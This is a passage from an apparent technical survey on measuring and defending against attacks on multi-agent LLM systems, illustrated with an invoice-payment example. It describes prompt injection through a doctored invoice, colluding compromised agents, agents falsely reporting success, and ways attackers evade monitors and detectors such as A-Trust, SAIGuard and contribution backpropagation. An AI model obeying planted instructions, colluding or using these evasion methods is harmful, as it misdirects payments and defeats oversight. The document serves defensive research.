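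| | Agent manipulation | Message corruption | User instruction hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component changed | The checker's profile, which gains a rule to replace the account number | The reader's message to the checker, in which 17 becomes 82 | The invoice, which gains a line telling the system to pay account 82 |
| Also held fixed | The invoice, the other profiles and both links | The invoice, all profiles and the other link | All profiles, both links and the account number printed on the invoice |
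| Check that the right component changed | The checker receives 17, and only its profile differs from the approved copy | The reader sends 17 and the checker receives 82 | All profiles match, and each message arrives as it was sent |
| Success check | The ledger shows 4,200 euros paid to account 82 | The same | The same |
| Harmless version | The profile gains an irrelevant rule | The same software handles the message but leaves it unchanged | The invoice gains an irrelevant line |

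Any extra rule or line might confuse the agents, so the tests include harmless versions. The researcher would run these alongside ordinary clean runs, and in both the ledger should show the money going to account 17. The tests should also use many invoices and several wordings of the planted rule and instruction, so that the result does not depend on one invoice or wording.

As designed, the attack in the message test would probably succeed almost every time because the checker cannot verify account numbers, so the result would not measure how carefully the checker works. A second set of tests could instead change the amount from 4,200 to 9,200 euros, which the checker can catch. Comparing the three success rates would then show whether a false amount is more likely to get through when it comes from the checker itself, a corrupted message or an instruction in the invoice.

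The agent manipulation and user instruction hijacking tests also have a single-agent version, in which one agent reads the invoice, checks it and pays. The researcher can add the rule to that agent's profile or the instruction to its invoice, and compare the results to see whether dividing the work makes the attack easier. Message corruption has no single-agent version because it needs a link between agents to attack, so it is compared with the run in which the message passes through unchanged.

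Finally, the set needs an invoice from a supplier that really has changed banks, and the clerk's confirmation that account 82 is correct. The system should pay this invoice. Without this case, a system that refused every payment to an unfamiliar account would get a perfect score.

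## How attack success is measured and compared

An attack success rate (ASR) needs a measure of useful work beside it, because a system that crashes whenever it opens an invoice has an ASR of zero for attacks hidden in invoices. The ASR also depends on what researchers count as one case, which cases they include, how many tries they give the attacker and how they check the outcome.

### Utility with and without an attack

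*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports two measures of useful work alongside the ASR: benign utility, the share of the user's tasks that an agent solves when it is not attacked, and utility under attack, the share it solves when it is. Among 2024 models, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task too, as CAMEL may have done.

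Utility under attack reflects harm that the ASR misses. For example, an invoice that confuses the agents without redirecting the money still leaves the supplier unpaid. Most models in AgentDojo lost 10–25 percentage points of utility under attack.

Benign utility, the share of harmless tasks an agent completes, helps distinguish defenses with similar ASRs. In *CT0* (2026), one guard cut successful attacks on an agent from 16 to 4 out of 64, but completed harmless tasks fell from 23 to 13 out of 32. A second guard allowed only 2 attacks, and the agent still completed 22 harmless tasks.

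Papers can also define utility under attack differently. In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues count a task only if the agent solves it without any side effect the attacker wanted. An and colleagues check only whether the system solved the user's task. When they hijacked LLM Debate's coding tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the ASR was 100% and utility under attack was 34.22%, so every program that solved the user's problem also contained the attacker's addition. Utility under attack would have been zero by AgentDojo's rule.

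### Messages, agents and runs

Suppose a researcher runs the three-agent invoice system ten times with a planted instruction to pay account 82. Each run has two messages between agents, one from the reader to the checker and one from the checker to the payer. The results below are invented.

| Outcome | Runs | Messages requesting payment to 82 | Agents that accepted 82 | Payments to 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
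| The reader ignores the instruction | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The checker stops it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The payer stops it | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The money goes to 82 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 9 of 20 | 11 of 30 | 2 of 10 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is 45% per message, 37% per agent and 20% per complete run. If success means at least one agent accepted the instruction, the rate is 60%. All four figures are correct, but the clerk's employer would care most about the per-run rate, while an engineer deciding where to put a monitor would learn more from the per-message rate.

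The gap can be just as wide in real experiments. In *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five GPT-4o agents debated questions before an orchestrator gave the final answer. When three agents colluded, the system got 28.30% of the questions it had answered correctly without an attack wrong. Yet only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The colluders mostly persuaded the orchestrator rather than the other debaters. In one run, both honest agents began with the right film title and ended up unsure, and the orchestrator cited the agreement of the three colluders.

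### Which cases are eligible

Liu and colleagues leave out questions that the system already got wrong in the clean run, because the attack cannot have caused those errors. If y is the answer under attack, y_c the answer in the clean run and y* the correct answer, then

ASR = (number of tasks with y_c = y* and y ≠ y*) / (number of tasks with y_c = y*)

The 28.30% works out to 15 of 53 questions, out of 100 in the test. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) uses a broader definition of success for attacks that aim only to make the answer wrong: a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, counts any final solution that differs in meaning from the correct one. If the other 47 questions in the GPT-4o debates stayed wrong under attack, the same 100 runs would have an ASR of 62% under this definition.

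Counting only tasks that the system answered correctly in a clean run does not remove chance errors. The MADBench results give a rough idea of how common these errors are. When the compromised GPT-4o agents pursued another goal, such as raising costs, 1.89–3.77% of the correct answers still became wrong. With GPT-6 Astra, collusion to cause wrong answers had an ASR of 3.28% (2 of 61 questions), which is within that range. A second clean run would show how many answers change without an attack.

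### One attempt or many

If the ten invoice runs were two attempts at each of five invoices, and the two payments came from different invoices, the attacker succeeded on 40% of the invoices and in 20% of the attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to count success per request when one method gets more attempts than another. In a jailbreaking study on Llama 2 13B, a new method had an ASR of 89% and an established one 31%, but the new method had 392 sampled responses per request and the established method had one.

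An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each. They used a setting that made its responses highly variable and got at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests.

Counting the best of many attempts is reasonable if the attacker can keep trying, as someone who sends an invoice every month can, but the result should not be compared with a single-attempt figure. *DUMA-Bench* measures repetition from the defender's side, estimating the chance that a system passes k runs in a row. If the system passed c of n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c passes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. A system that passes 8 of 10 runs scores 80% for one run but 47% for three.

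### Checking whether the attack worked

String matching, which ACIArena uses for most of its cases, can count a warning as a successful attack if the warning contains the target text. It can also miss successful attacks. *Spider-Sense* (2026) points out that an agent can carry out an attack without mentioning it in its final reply. If an attack makes a payment agent send money to account 82, but the agent reports only "invoice paid", a search of the reply for "82" would miss it. A match is stronger evidence of success if the text can come only from the action. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) explains that in Agent Security Bench, a test set for single agents, the simulated attacker's tool returns the target text when an agent calls it.

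A program-state check looks for changes in records such as a bank ledger or an outbox, so it does not depend on the agents' own reports. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), false claims of success accounted for 75.8% of failures in a test of coding agents that explicitly signal when they have finished.

But state checks can be too strict. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated fully compromised models in AgentDojo with no defence, and the check still credited only 75% of the attacks that sent money. Across the benchmark, some attacks scored as failures even though the injected call ran, because something they needed, such as the data to steal, was not yet available. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore reports a strict rate, which requires the attacker's exact goal, and a relaxed rate, which also counts attempts with wrong or missing details. If the payer sent 2,400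 euros to account 82 when the attacker wanted 4,200, only the relaxed rate would count the attack.

Measures of attack success can also overcount. Liu and colleagues compare every file read or change with a list of authorised ones. On questions that needed only an answer, their GPT-4o orchestrator sometimes saved its answer to a file, which the list did not allow. The measure does not subtract unauthorised actions that also occur in clean runs, so the rates of 49–74% with three compromised agents may include actions unrelated to the attack.

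A model judge can assess outcomes that no simple rule captures, such as whether advice is misleading. But it reads text that an attacker may have written, and Debenedetti and colleagues warn that a successful injection could hijack the judge as well. It also makes ordinary mistakes. If α is the true ASR, the expected measured rate is

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. One measures 46% and the other 60%. Those results follow if the judge recognises 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures on the first system, against 90% and 30% on the second.

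A judge's mistakes matter most when attacks rarely succeed. *ASEval* (2026) compared its judge with human labels on 200 agent runs and found five false positives and two false negatives. The published scores imply that 50 attacks succeeded, close to the 53 the judge reported. With the same error rates, though, a true ASR of 1% would be measured as about 4.3%, and most of the reported successes would be false.

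None of these checks shows why an attack failed. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) notes that the ASR is the same whether the model recognised the malicious content or the surrounding software blocked the action. A failed tool call can also be mistaken for a refusal.

### The Propagation Vulnerability Index

An average ASR does not show whether attacks have to start near the end of a system to work. An and colleagues address this with their Propagation Vulnerability Index (PVI). They compromise each agent in turn, measure the ASR, and weight it by L, the smallest number of steps from that agent to the final response:

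PVI = Σ_i (L_i / Σ_j L_j) × ASR_i

Suppose the reader, checker and payer are 3, 2 and 1 steps from the final response, and attacks on them succeed 30%, 50% and 90% of the time. The weights are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, so

PVI = (3 × 30% + 2 × 50% + 1 × 90%) / 6 ≈ 47%

The plain mean is about 57%. If the success rates were reversed, to 90% for the reader and 30% for the payer, the mean would stay the same but the PVI would rise to 67%. A lower PVI is better, so systems score better if they stop attacks from distant agents before those attacks reach the end.

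This method gives the least weight to the agent closest to the result, and the 47% figure doesn't show that an attacker can exploit the payer nine times out of ten. An agent's distance from the result also doesn't measure how likely it is to be compromised. For example, an outside vendor might run the payer, while the company keeps the reader on its own machine.

The PVI also does not distinguish the spread of an attack from general weakness among the agents. If every agent has an ASR of 80%, the PVI is 80% regardless of the distances. Low utility can also produce a low PVI, which makes CAMEL's apparent success at containing attacks hard to interpret. Publishing each agent's ASR alongside the PVI would solve most of these problems.

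### Did interaction cause the failure?

An attack on several agents may succeed for reasons unrelated to there being more than one. Yang and colleagues distinguish four cases that need different comparisons. The examples in the table are invented.

| Effect | Invoice example | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | One agent working alone obeys the planted instruction as often as the chain does | The rate stays about the same without the other agents |
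| Amplified | One agent obeys in 10% of runs, the chain in 30% | The rate falls without the other agents |
| Composition-induced | The checker confirms the price, and the payer takes this to cover the account number too | The failure disappears when one agent does both steps |
| Structurally multi-agent | Two agents that must approve payments independently collude | Keep both agents and vary how they coordinate |

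Collusion has no single-agent version, because removing an agent also removes the independence the company wanted to protect. Liu and colleagues therefore kept three compromised GPT-4o agents and changed only how they worked together. The attack success rate was 28.30% when the agents backed the same wrong answer and 11.32% when each chose its own wrong answer.

For attacks that can also target a single agent, Liu and colleagues divide the attack's success rate in the debate system by its success rate against an agent working alone. A ratio above 1 means debate amplified the attack. With false documents in the agents' databases, the ratio for wrong answers was 0.74, so debate appeared to help. But the attack poisoned the lone agent's database and only three of the five debaters' databases, so some of the benefit may have come from the two clean databases rather than the debate. Poisoning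 all five would test whether debate itself helps.

When instructions were planted in files, debate made unauthorised reads and changes 1.2 to 3 times as common as they were with a lone agent. These ratios don't show the underlying rates, since a rise from 1% to 3% gives the same ratio as one from 30% to 90%. Several of the published ratios are infinite because the lone agent's rate was zero.

One pair of runs shows how debate could create a failure. The user asked only for an address update, and the planted instruction was only to read a bill. A lone GPT-4o agent read the bill and updated the address. In the debate, two of the five agents first recommended paying the bill, then all five did, and the orchestrator sent 98.70. Repeated runs would be needed to show that the debate, rather than chance, caused the payment.

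### An audit of 44 evaluations

Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations in their September 2026 survey, and few had the evidence needed to attribute a failure to interaction.

| What the evaluation includes | Works that include it | Works considered |
|---|---|---|
| An ASR calculated from its own tests | 13 | 44 |
| A single-agent comparison, for inherited or amplified effects | 6 | 21 |
| A comparison that varies the relation under study, where no single-agent version makes sense | 12 | 36 |
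| Agents that can join during a run | 2 | 44 |
| An explicit dependency graph, where the study used full execution traces | 1 | 20 |

The groups of 21 and 36 works overlap because some test more than one kind of effect. In the two works where membership could change, agents could only create new agents under the same administrator.

The 13 works that calculate an attack success rate (ASR) use different units and conditions for success. Yang and colleagues recommend putting the unit in the name, as in "per-message ASR" or "per-run ASR", and stating exactly which event counts as a success.

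A full trace records what every agent did and in what order, but not what caused each action. If the reader agent receives a false account number and the payer agent later uses it, the payer might have got it elsewhere. A dependency graph would record which message or memory each action drew on. Even then, the researcher should rerun the system without the suspected link to see whether the payment still goes through.

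### Comparing published percentages

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and the tests measure those quantities accurately. Most pairs of figures from different papers on multi-agent attacks fail the first condition. For example, the 93.1% that He and colleagues report for Agent-in-the-Middle on biology questions is the share of answers whose letter is four places after the correct one. The 100% that An and colleagues report for hijacking MetaGPT is the share of programs that contain the attacker's addition, so the seven-point difference doesn't show which system is safer.

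Comparisons within one paper are usually more reliable, because the task, the attack text and the check stay the same. They can still mislead if the judge makes more mistakes on one system than another, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack method. A small difference between two low attack success rates needs particular caution, because false positives and chance errors may account for all of it.

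Readers can seldom correct these problems after publication, because papers often report only totals and don't explain how they calculated the ASR. Detailed records of each run would let readers make these corrections. With the messages, the agents' decisions and the bank ledger from the ten invoice runs, anyone could calculate the rate per message, per agent, per run or per invoice, and compare it with another study that used the same unit.

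## How defences perform against the three scenarios

If an attacker changed account 17 to 82 in the reader's message on its way to the checker, a digital signature on the message would reveal the change. A signature would not detect a manipulated checker, which would sign its false message with its own valid key, or a doctored invoice, which would lead uncompromised agents to sign the attacker's request. Some defences inspect a message's origin, its content or the agent that sent it, and they help only if the attack changes what they inspect. Others limit what an agent may do, regardless of who asks, and they help only if the attack needs something they restrict.

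### Checking where a message came from

Laws and colleagues, who studied malicious agents in hop-by-hop delegation, also designed a signing protocol for such systems. The user signs the task together with a deadline and a list of the agents allowed to work on it. Each agent then signs its own message, which contains a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if anyone alters the text. Leaving out the timestamp, the message at step i is

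m_i = (ID, i, D, sender, receiver, work done, work left, allowed agents, H(m_{i−1}))

where ID identifies the task, D is the deadline and H is the hash function. Each fingerprint covers the message before it, so an agent that deletes or rewrites earlier work breaks the chain. The receiver can check the whole chain before acting, which takes milliseconds in a task that lasts most of a minute.

In tests on GPT-6.1 Sol, these checks caught agents that rewrote the user's task or tampered with the record of completed work while the task was still running. The checks could not show which of two agents was to blame, because a failed check may mean that the sender sent a bad message or that the receiver is making a false accusation.

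An agent that signs a wrong answer has followed the protocol, so checking signatures cannot detect the error. For these cases, an auditor running on GPT-6.1 Sol reads the full record after the task and names the agent responsible. It named the right agent in 83% of runs with a false intermediate result, 92% of runs in which an agent always chose the least capable of the other agents, and at least 99% of runs for every other attack it judged. However, its instructions state that an attack has taken place, so it has to name an agent. The tests do not show how often it would blame an honest agent after an ordinary mistake. It also runs too late to stop a payment made during the task.

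The signed request gives some protection against user instruction hijacking, because every later agent can read the clerk's own words. But the clerk wrote only "pay this invoice", without specifying the account. A rogue browser extension could also change the request before the clerk signs it.

### A-Trust: scoring the message

A-Trust, which He and colleagues introduced in *To trust or not to trust*, looks for signs of an untrustworthy message inside a language model. As a model processes text, attention weights determine how much each earlier piece of text (a token) influences the current one. The model computes them in many layers, each with several parallel "heads". A-Trust gives Llama-3.1-8B the message M along with the task, the message history and a harmless agent profile. For head h in layer l, it calculates

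Attn^{l,h}(M) = (∏ α_i)^{1/|M|}

where α_i is the weight from the last token to the i-th token of the message and |M| is the message's length in tokens. Averaging over the layers leaves one number for each of the model's 32 heads.

Six simple classifiers use these numbers to estimate the probabilities that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. He and colleagues trained them on more than 20,000 messages, in which each bad message had only one of these faults. If any probability exceeds its threshold, the system drops the message.

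The tests used small CAMEL systems running on Llama-3.1-8B. The four attacks were the refusal version of Agent-in-the-Middle (AiTM), AutoInject, AutoTransform and a misinformation attack from *NetSafe*. A-Trust flagged 77–90% of malicious messages and 7–10% of messages in clean runs. It cut AiTM's success rate from 74–95% to 14–25%.

For the other three attacks, the success rate is the share of wrong answers, including those the system would have given anyway. On physics questions in a complete graph, AutoInject raised this share from 39.6% to 74.5%, and A-Trust brought it down to 49.1%, removing about three-quarters of the added errors. He and colleagues say that accuracy on clean tasks fell by less than 2%, but in their results, errors on programming tasks rose by 4.1 percentage points.

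Factual errors are the hardest to detect this way. With a single threshold, the factual classifier wrongly flagged 33% of acceptable messages, so the full system refers uncertain cases to a Gemini model with access to Google Search. But a search engine cannot confirm a supplier's bank account, and a message that gives account 82 is as relevant and well written as one that gives account 17.

A-Trust also keeps a record for each agent and removes any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. This removed the offending agent in every attack test and removed no agents in clean runs. But in AiTM and AutoInject, the agents that appear malicious are uncompromised, and only their messages are corrupted. Removing one of these agents removes a victim and leaves the attacker with access to the link. A message broker that altered one invoice in several hundred would also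 never push an agent past the 80% threshold.

### G-Safeguard and contribution backpropagation: finding the hostile agent

G-Safeguard, an earlier defence that many later papers use for comparison, judges agents by their place in the conversation as well as by what they write. According to *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it represents the agents' messages as a graph and applies a graph neural network, a model in which each node's state depends on its neighbours' states. The network learns from past runs in which people have labelled the harmful agents. When the network identifies a harmful agent in a new run, G-Safeguard cuts that agent's links to the others.

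Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation*, object that G-Safeguard uses only local signals and must be retrained when the topology changes. Their alternative needs no training. It starts with the system's final answer and works backwards to measure how much each agent contributed to it:

1. It treats each agent in each round of discussion as a separate node, with an edge for every message to the next round.
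2. A separate LLM gives each edge a score g of 1 if the receiver's reply builds on the message, −1 if it contradicts the message, and 0 if the message made little difference.
3. In the last round, an agent scores 1 if its answer matches the system's and −1 if it does not.
4. For earlier rounds, the score of node i is S_i = (1/k_i) Σ_j g_ij S_j, where the sum covers the k_i nodes that received its message.
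5. Each agent's scores are averaged over the rounds. If an agent's average differs from the other agents' averages by at least 1.5 on average, the method deletes the messages it sent.

Suppose five agents discuss a question for two rounds, and one of them, the attacker, argues for a wrong answer that the other four reject. The attacker scores −1 in both rounds and the others score 1. The attacker's distance from the other agents is 2, compared with 0.5 for each honest agent, so the method flags the attacker.

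Wu and colleagues say that a successful attacker also stands out because its score becomes unusually high, but the formula does not guarantee this. If the attacker converts all four colleagues after the first round, it averages 1 and they average 0, so the distance is 1, which is below the threshold. The method would also flag an honest agent that was alone in having the right answer, because it would look the same as the failed attacker.

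In the main tests, agents running on GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions while compromised agents argued for wrong answers.

| | Flat system | Hierarchical system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy under attack, no defence | 76.3% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy with G-Safeguard | 83.7% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy with contribution backpropagation | 85.4% | 87.5% |

A single GPT-4o model scored 83.3%, so the attack made the undefended teams worse than one model alone. Either defence recovered most of the loss. The gap between the defences was wider when attackers copied other agents' answers but subtly changed their meaning. In a flat system, accuracy under this attack was 74% with no defence, 81% with G-Safeguard and 90% with contribution backpropagation.

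The results depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 1.5 to 1.7 cut the detection rate to 47%. The method suits discussions in which several agents answer the same question, but in the invoice chain each agent does a different job and none replies to another, so there is no majority for a hostile checker to deviate from.

### SAIGuard: predicting a message's effect

Cutting off an agent after it has acted may be too late, and the rest of the system loses whatever useful work that agent did. Shi and colleagues designed SAIGuard to check each message before delivery instead. A small trial with six agents partly motivated this design. In that trial, an attack changed no single agent's state by more than 3% but changed the system's combined state by 52%.

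SAIGuard converts each agent's role, memory, tools and history into a vector and adds the incoming message to the receiver's vector. A two-layer graph neural network then passes information along the links between agents, and each layer simulates one round of conversation. No agent has to read the message during the simulation.

To decide whether the predicted state is normal, SAIGuard uses a second network that has learned to reconstruct states from harmless runs. Unusual states should be harder to reconstruct. It sets its threshold from the reconstruction errors in those harmless runs:

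threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD is the median distance of the errors from their median, and a few extreme values barely affect it. SAIGuard flags a message if the error for the whole system or for any single agent is above its threshold. It blocks flagged messages that come from outside. If a flagged message comes from an honest agent and someone altered it on the way, SAIGuard discards it and asks the sender to write it again.

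The table gives attack success rates with GPT-4o-mini, averaged over four topologies. XG-Guard is another detector that isolates suspicious agents.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection on mathematics problems | 19.26% | 9.38% | 9.06% | 8.49% |
| Instructions to use the attacker's tool | 54.06% | 18.09% | 17.51% | 9.62% |
| Poisoned memory | 51.16% | 39.65% | 38.99% | 3.36% |
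| Messages altered in transit | 13.99% | 2.32% | 0.46% | 0.00% |

SAIGuard's biggest advantage is on poisoned memory, possibly partly because of how it intervenes. When it detects an attack on an agent's input, the test software replaces the malicious prompt with a harmless one. A company can replace a profile this way because it has an approved copy, but it has no clean copy of a doctored invoice.

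The simulation also contributes less than you would expect from the system's name. On the poisoned-memory data, the full system detected hazardous messages with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 98.68%, compared with 95.95% without the simulation.

Shi and colleagues describe the standard setting as 8 agents and 3 "attack instances". They refer to attacker agents in some tests but never say that the three instances are three agents. In the tests with altered messages, the instances cannot be hostile agents because the senders are honest. The results should therefore not be taken as evidence that SAIGuard works when three agents in eight are hostile, which would exceed the classical limit of two.

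### ACIArena's comparison of six defences

Most of these results come from tests on systems that the defence's designers set up. An and colleagues instead used their ACIArena attacks to test defences on existing systems. The table shows their results for AutoGen on coding tasks.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks solved without attack | Hijacking success | Disruption success | Exfiltration success |
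|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.78% | 92.78% | 96.44% | 54.00% |
| BERT detector | A small classifier looks for injected text | 45.56% | 96.39% | 99.78% | 36.67% |
| Delimiter | Markers separate outside content from instructions | 55.56% | 95.56% | 96.67% | 44.22% |
| Sandwich | The prompt repeats the user's task | 66.67% | 79.72% | 78.67% | 60.00% |
| AGrail | A separate agent runs safety checks | 32.22% | 35.56% | 96.44% | 29.33% |
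| G-Safeguard | A graph detector isolates suspicious agents | 40.00% | 67.22% | 96.44% | 34.00% |
| ACI-Sentinel | A model keeps only content relevant to the task | 52.22% | 8.06% | 82.89% | 0.22% |

An and colleagues do not name the model used in these defence tests. In their main results without defences, which use GPT-4o-mini, the hijacking success rate is 80.83% for AutoGen and 100% for MetaGPT. In the defence tests, the undefended rates are 92.78% and 79.44%. Repeated runs of the same cases varied far less than these two sets of results differ, so the defence tests probably used a different model. Each defence should be compared only with the undefended row in its own table.

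ACI-Sentinel is the paper's own proposal. After each agent's step, a language model compares the agent's answer with the user's question and copies, word for word, only the parts that help to answer it. The model can therefore leave out an attack without recognising it. For example, it omits code that contacts the attacker's web address because that code does not help to solve the user's problem.

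This also explains why ACI-Sentinel did little against disruption on AutoGen. A wrong step in a solution is still relevant to the problem. In the invoice system, ACI-Sentinel would remove an order to skip the price check but keep account 82, because a payment needs an account number. On AgentVerse, disruption succeeded more often with ACI-Sentinel (73.78%) than with no defence (60.44%). Repeating the user's task worked better than ACI-Sentinel against disruption on all three systems tested, although An and colleagues write that ACI-Sentinel outperforms all other defences.

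Repeating the task worked especially well on MetaGPT against hijacking, which fell from 79.44% to 10%, and disruption, which fell from 79.56% to zero. But exfiltration rose from 60.44% to 71.56%. An and colleagues think this is because their exfiltration attacks present the theft as part of the user's task, so repeating the task reinforces the attack too.

G-Safeguard reduced hijacking on all three systems but made disruption more common on AgentVerse and MetaGPT. According to An and colleagues, its designers assumed that all agents have the same profile and that a majority vote decides the answer. In MetaGPT, every agent has a different job, so isolating the engineer removes the only agent that writes the code.

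### Restricting what each agent can do

Limits on an agent's authority don't depend on detecting the attack. If the reader agent has no tool for sending money, an attacker who gains control of it through an altered profile, a corrupted message or a doctored invoice cannot use it to send money directly.

Paul and Nandy combined such limits with three other defences in their six-agent system for analysing company filings. They defined 14 attacks in four categories, wrote 50 versions of each, and ran them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They counted an attack as successful if it got an agent to act outside its permitted role, and reported the highest success rate among the three models.

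The four defences work as follows:

- Signing gives each message a cryptographic signature and a provenance record, which lists the originating agent, the task and everyone who contributed earlier.
- Sanitising checks every message that enters or leaves an agent for the expected structure, for instructions and for excessive length.
- Scoped access gives each agent only the tools that its role needs. Software outside the model enforces this, so no prompt can change it.
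- Anomaly detection compares the pattern of messages with the pattern expected for the task.

| Defence | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Inter-agent injection | Cascading injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| With signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| With sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| With scoped access | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
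| With anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| With all four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the combination cut overall attack success from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 31.2% is an average weighted by the number of attacks in each category. The same weighting gives 3.2% for the bottom row, rather than the reported 4.2%. Either figure is a large improvement, but some of the underlying results are hard to explain.

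The most puzzling figure is the 2.8% success rate reported for inter-agent attacks with signing. The attacker in this study controls only content, so a real agent passes the hostile text on and would sign the message with a valid key. Paul and Nandy say that signing prevents three of the four inter-agent attacks. The fourth, which fills the receiver's context with long messages, succeeded 28% of the time without signing. Even if the other three never succeeded, that attack alone would keep the category's average at 7%. Sanitising is puzzling for the opposite reason, because it had no effect on inter-agent injection even though it limits message length and looks for instructions at every boundary between agents.

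With scoped access, Paul and Nandy saw no agent use a tool outside its role, because the software made that impossible. Many attacks still succeeded because an agent can misuse the tools it has. The records agent in the earlier invoice example has permission to edit supplier accounts, which is all the attacker needs. A tighter limit, such as allowing an account change only after someone has phoned the supplier on a known number, would help even if nobody identified the attacker.

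The evidence comes from a workshop paper by Paul and Nandy that covers one system and older models. They report a 4.7% increase in running time and a 2.3% false-positive rate for the sanitiser, but not how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed.

### ControlValve: restricting the order of calls

One defence against control-flow hijacking uses a model to check whether each message still serves the user's goal. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) show in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* that attackers can evade such checks, even when an advanced model performs them. They also argue that safety and usefulness conflict here, since an orchestrator's value comes from its ability to change its plan.

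Their own defence, ControlValve, adapts control-flow integrity, an established technique that stops a program from jumping to instructions outside a map of permitted routes. ControlValve first generates graphs of the permitted sequences of agent calls. Then, as the system runs, it blocks any call that does not follow a graph. It also applies rules about when each call is allowed. A language model writes these rules without needing examples of attacks.

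For an invoice payment, the graph might allow the orchestrator to call the reader, the checker and the payer in that order. A fake error message could still lead the orchestrator to try calling the records agent to change a supplier's bank details, but ControlValve would block the call. If the company wants the same workflow to handle suppliers that really have changed banks, the graph must include that call, and protection then depends on the rule attached to the call.

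A permitted sequence of calls can also carry false information. When a manipulated checker approves an invoice for goods that never arrived, it acts at the expected point and calls only the expected agents. ControlValve therefore works better against attacks that redirect the work than against attacks that corrupt it. It also needs a trusted controller that can see and block every call. Laws and colleagues note that hop-by-hop systems have no such controller.

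### Attackers who adapt

An and colleagues tested ACI-Sentinel against attacks adapted to it by rerunning their automatic attack refinement on systems it protected. The defence still helped, but hijacking success rose from 6.67% to 36.67% on AutoGen, from 3.33% to 13.33% on AgentVerse and from zero to 10% on MetaGPT. These figures are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so each probably represents about 30 cases.

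Wu and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on contribution backpropagation. In one, a compromised agent reversed the scores used to detect it. In the other, compromised agents knew the topology, the scoring method and their neighbours' current scores, and could alternate between right and wrong answers to avoid standing out. The second attack lowered detection to 81–82%, but accuracy fell only from 86% to 83% in the flat system and from 87% to 85% in the hierarchical one. The drop was small partly because the method sometimes removed honest agents that were repeating the attacker's claims, so missing the attacker did less harm.

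He and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks on A-Trust but do not run any. They argue that an attacker would need access to the trust scores, which outsiders do not have. But A-Trust uses Llama-3.1-8B, which anyone can download, so an attacker could train similar classifiers and practise attacks on them. He and colleagues also consider an agent that behaves well until it has built up trust, and say that message checks would catch it when its behaviour changed. That depends on A-Trust recognising the first harmful message.

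SAIGuard's published tests include no attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker might evade it with small edits, because a message with one wrong digit has almost the same vector as the original. Paul and Nandy refined their attacks to get past the agents' safety instructions, but kept the attacks fixed when they added the four defences. They cite a review of 78 studies in which adaptive attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

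Rules enforced outside the model are harder to defeat by trial and error. Rewording a request thousands of times does not give the reader agent a payment tool. The attacker has to find an action that the rules allow, such as the change to the supplier record, so security depends on how well the rules are written.

### The cost to useful work

In An and colleagues' tests, AGrail cut hijacking on MetaGPT from 79.44% to 11.67%, but the share of coding tasks solved when there was no attack fell from 57.78% to 6.67%. The BERT detector lowered that share to 25.56% and increased hijacking. ACI-Sentinel lowered it less, to 44.44%, but cutting content is risky in jobs that depend on background information. For example, a strict filter might remove the reader's remark that "bank details are not yet confirmed" because it does not answer the question of whom to pay.

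Some defences made systems more useful under attack, but the effect depended on the system. ACI-Sentinel raised the share of tasks solved during hijacking attempts from 27.50% to 34.44% in AutoGen but lowered it from 52.78% to 36.67% in AgentVerse.

When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a company processes 1,000 invoices a month, one of them hostile, and each involves two messages between agents. If a detector wrongly flags 8% of harmless messages, which is typical of A-Trust's clean runs, and its errors are independent, about 15% of genuine invoices will have at least one message flagged (1 − 0.92²). Staff would have to check roughly 150 genuine invoices to find one attack. Peigné and colleagues saw a similar problem when safety instructions led agents to reject harmless requests.

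Restricting only the most dangerous action causes less delay than checking every message. Few suppliers change banks in any month, so a phone call for each change would hold up only a handful of payments. Contribution backpropagation, which scores every message, added 9–11% to running time in Wu and colleagues' tests. A-Trust took 0.41 seconds on average to assess a message, compared with 11.71 seconds when GPT-4o was asked to rate it.

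### Recovering after an attack

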